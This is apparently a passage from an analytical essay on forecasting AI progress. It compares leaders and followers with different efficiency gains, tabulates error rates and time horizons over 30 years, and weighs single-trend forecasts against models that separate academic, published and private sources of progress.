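A growing gap in efficiency doesn't always mean a growing gap in what models can do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer who spends a constant amount on training with one whose spending grows exponentially. After t years, each developer's starting effective compute has grown by:

- (a · h)^t for the developer with the constant budget
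- (a · h · i)^t for the developer with the growing budget

Here a is the yearly gain from better methods and data, h is the gain from cheaper hardware, and i is the growth in spending. Both developers benefit equally from a and h.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If a measure has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Few useful measures grow that slowly. METR's time horizon, for instance, seems to grow as a power of compute, so the leader would stay ahead.

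They illustrate the difference with two software engineers. The first checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Once models are nearly always right, a better one helps this engineer little. The second wants to assign the longest possible task, so always benefits from a better model.

This calculation leaves out private methods because a is the same for everyone. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow followers substantially, but argue that their result still holds in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. By their own definitions, the result requires even less, because cheaper hardware alone would keep the follower improving.

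Combining their approach with the three-source example shows how long the "long run" might be. They calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose the leader and the follower both start with a 10% error rate and always have equal physical compute, but the leader's methods improve by 3× per year and the follower's by 1.55×. In a simple model they cite, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate at each step of a task.

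| Years | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Difference in percentage points | Leader's time horizon relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1× |
| 3 | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.1 | 1.4× |
| 10 | 1.8% | 5.1% | 3.2 | 2.8× |
| 20 | 0.34% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 7.6× |
| 30 | 0.06% | 1.3% | 1.2 | 21× |

The difference in error rates grows for about a decade and then shrinks, while the ratio of time horizons keeps rising. Extrapolating present rates for 30 years is unwise, but the table shows why a 7× gap in efficiency can look small on one test and important on another. It also shows that expecting eventual convergence is little help to someone planning for the next five years.

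### The case for a single trend

The best argument for using a single trend is that the total can stay steady while its composition changes. The academic share of Barnett's techniques fell from 40% before 2020 to 12% afterwards, yet Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic change in the overall rate. A forecaster in 2019 could have done reasonably well by extending the total without noticing the shift, whereas forecasting each source separately would have required predicting the decline of one and the rise of the other. Both findings are rough, so this is only suggestive.

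Steady totals are also plausible because sources can replace each other. When a researcher moves from a university to a company, one contribution falls and another rises. If one group misses an idea, another may find it soon afterwards, as DeepMind might have done with attention. If the three contributions stay constant, so does their sum, and the three-source model gives the same forecast for the leader as the single trend.

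The extra detail also makes the model harder to estimate. The exponential needs only one growth rate, but the three-source model needs a productivity, a published fraction and the inputs for each source, as well as three exponents. Even the best data may not be enough to estimate these. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out how well research labour can replace compute. They tried two versions of their model, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Academic groups and open-source projects are harder to measure, because their staff and compute are spread over many institutions and volunteers.

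Uncertainty about total progress is often larger than uncertainty about the private share. Anson Ho's range of 2× to 50× per year corresponds to a gain of 8× to 125,000× over three years. If total progress is 3× per year and the private share is between 20% and 80%, the gap after three years is between 1.9× and 14×. A better estimate of the total would therefore be more useful for predicting the best model than a better estimate of the private share.

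The AI Futures Project notes that Tom Davidson's 2023 model originally predicted AI that could do nearly everything people can by 2040. Compute and algorithmic progress then grew faster than expected. With updated figures for both, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so its growth rates were more of a problem than its structure.

A steady trend can also break, as the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss did in 2026. A line fitted to earlier data would have missed the acceleration, and a model that treats each source of progress separately probably would have too, unless the forecaster knew what was happening inside the company.

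### Choosing between the two

A single trend with a wide range is the better choice for predicting the best available model over the next year or two. Over longer periods, a forecaster should use the version that depends on research input, because neither staff nor compute can keep tripling indefinitely. If the gain from new methods depends on scale, the forecast should also replace C = A · T with a formula in which that gain changes with compute.

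Forecasts about access, such as how long a lead will last or when a small developer will match today's best model, require more than a single trend. The forecaster also has to know how much progress is private and how soon it leaks. Two terms are enough, one for shared progress and one for private, because a follower who uses a published method gets the same benefit whether it came from a university or from volunteers.

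All three sources matter when a decision would affect one of them, such as a cut in university funding, a rule about publication or a limit on compute. In these cases, it is safer to compare scenarios than to predict a date, and to check whether their ranking holds under other plausible numbers. In the example, the follower loses more when labs stop publishing than when the academic contribution halves. That ranking would reverse if academic groups contributed more than 30% of progress instead of 15%, with the labs' published work unchanged. The academic share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed ranges from zero to over a third, depending on how an analyst divides the credit for the transformer, so we can't yet tell from the model which change would do more harm.
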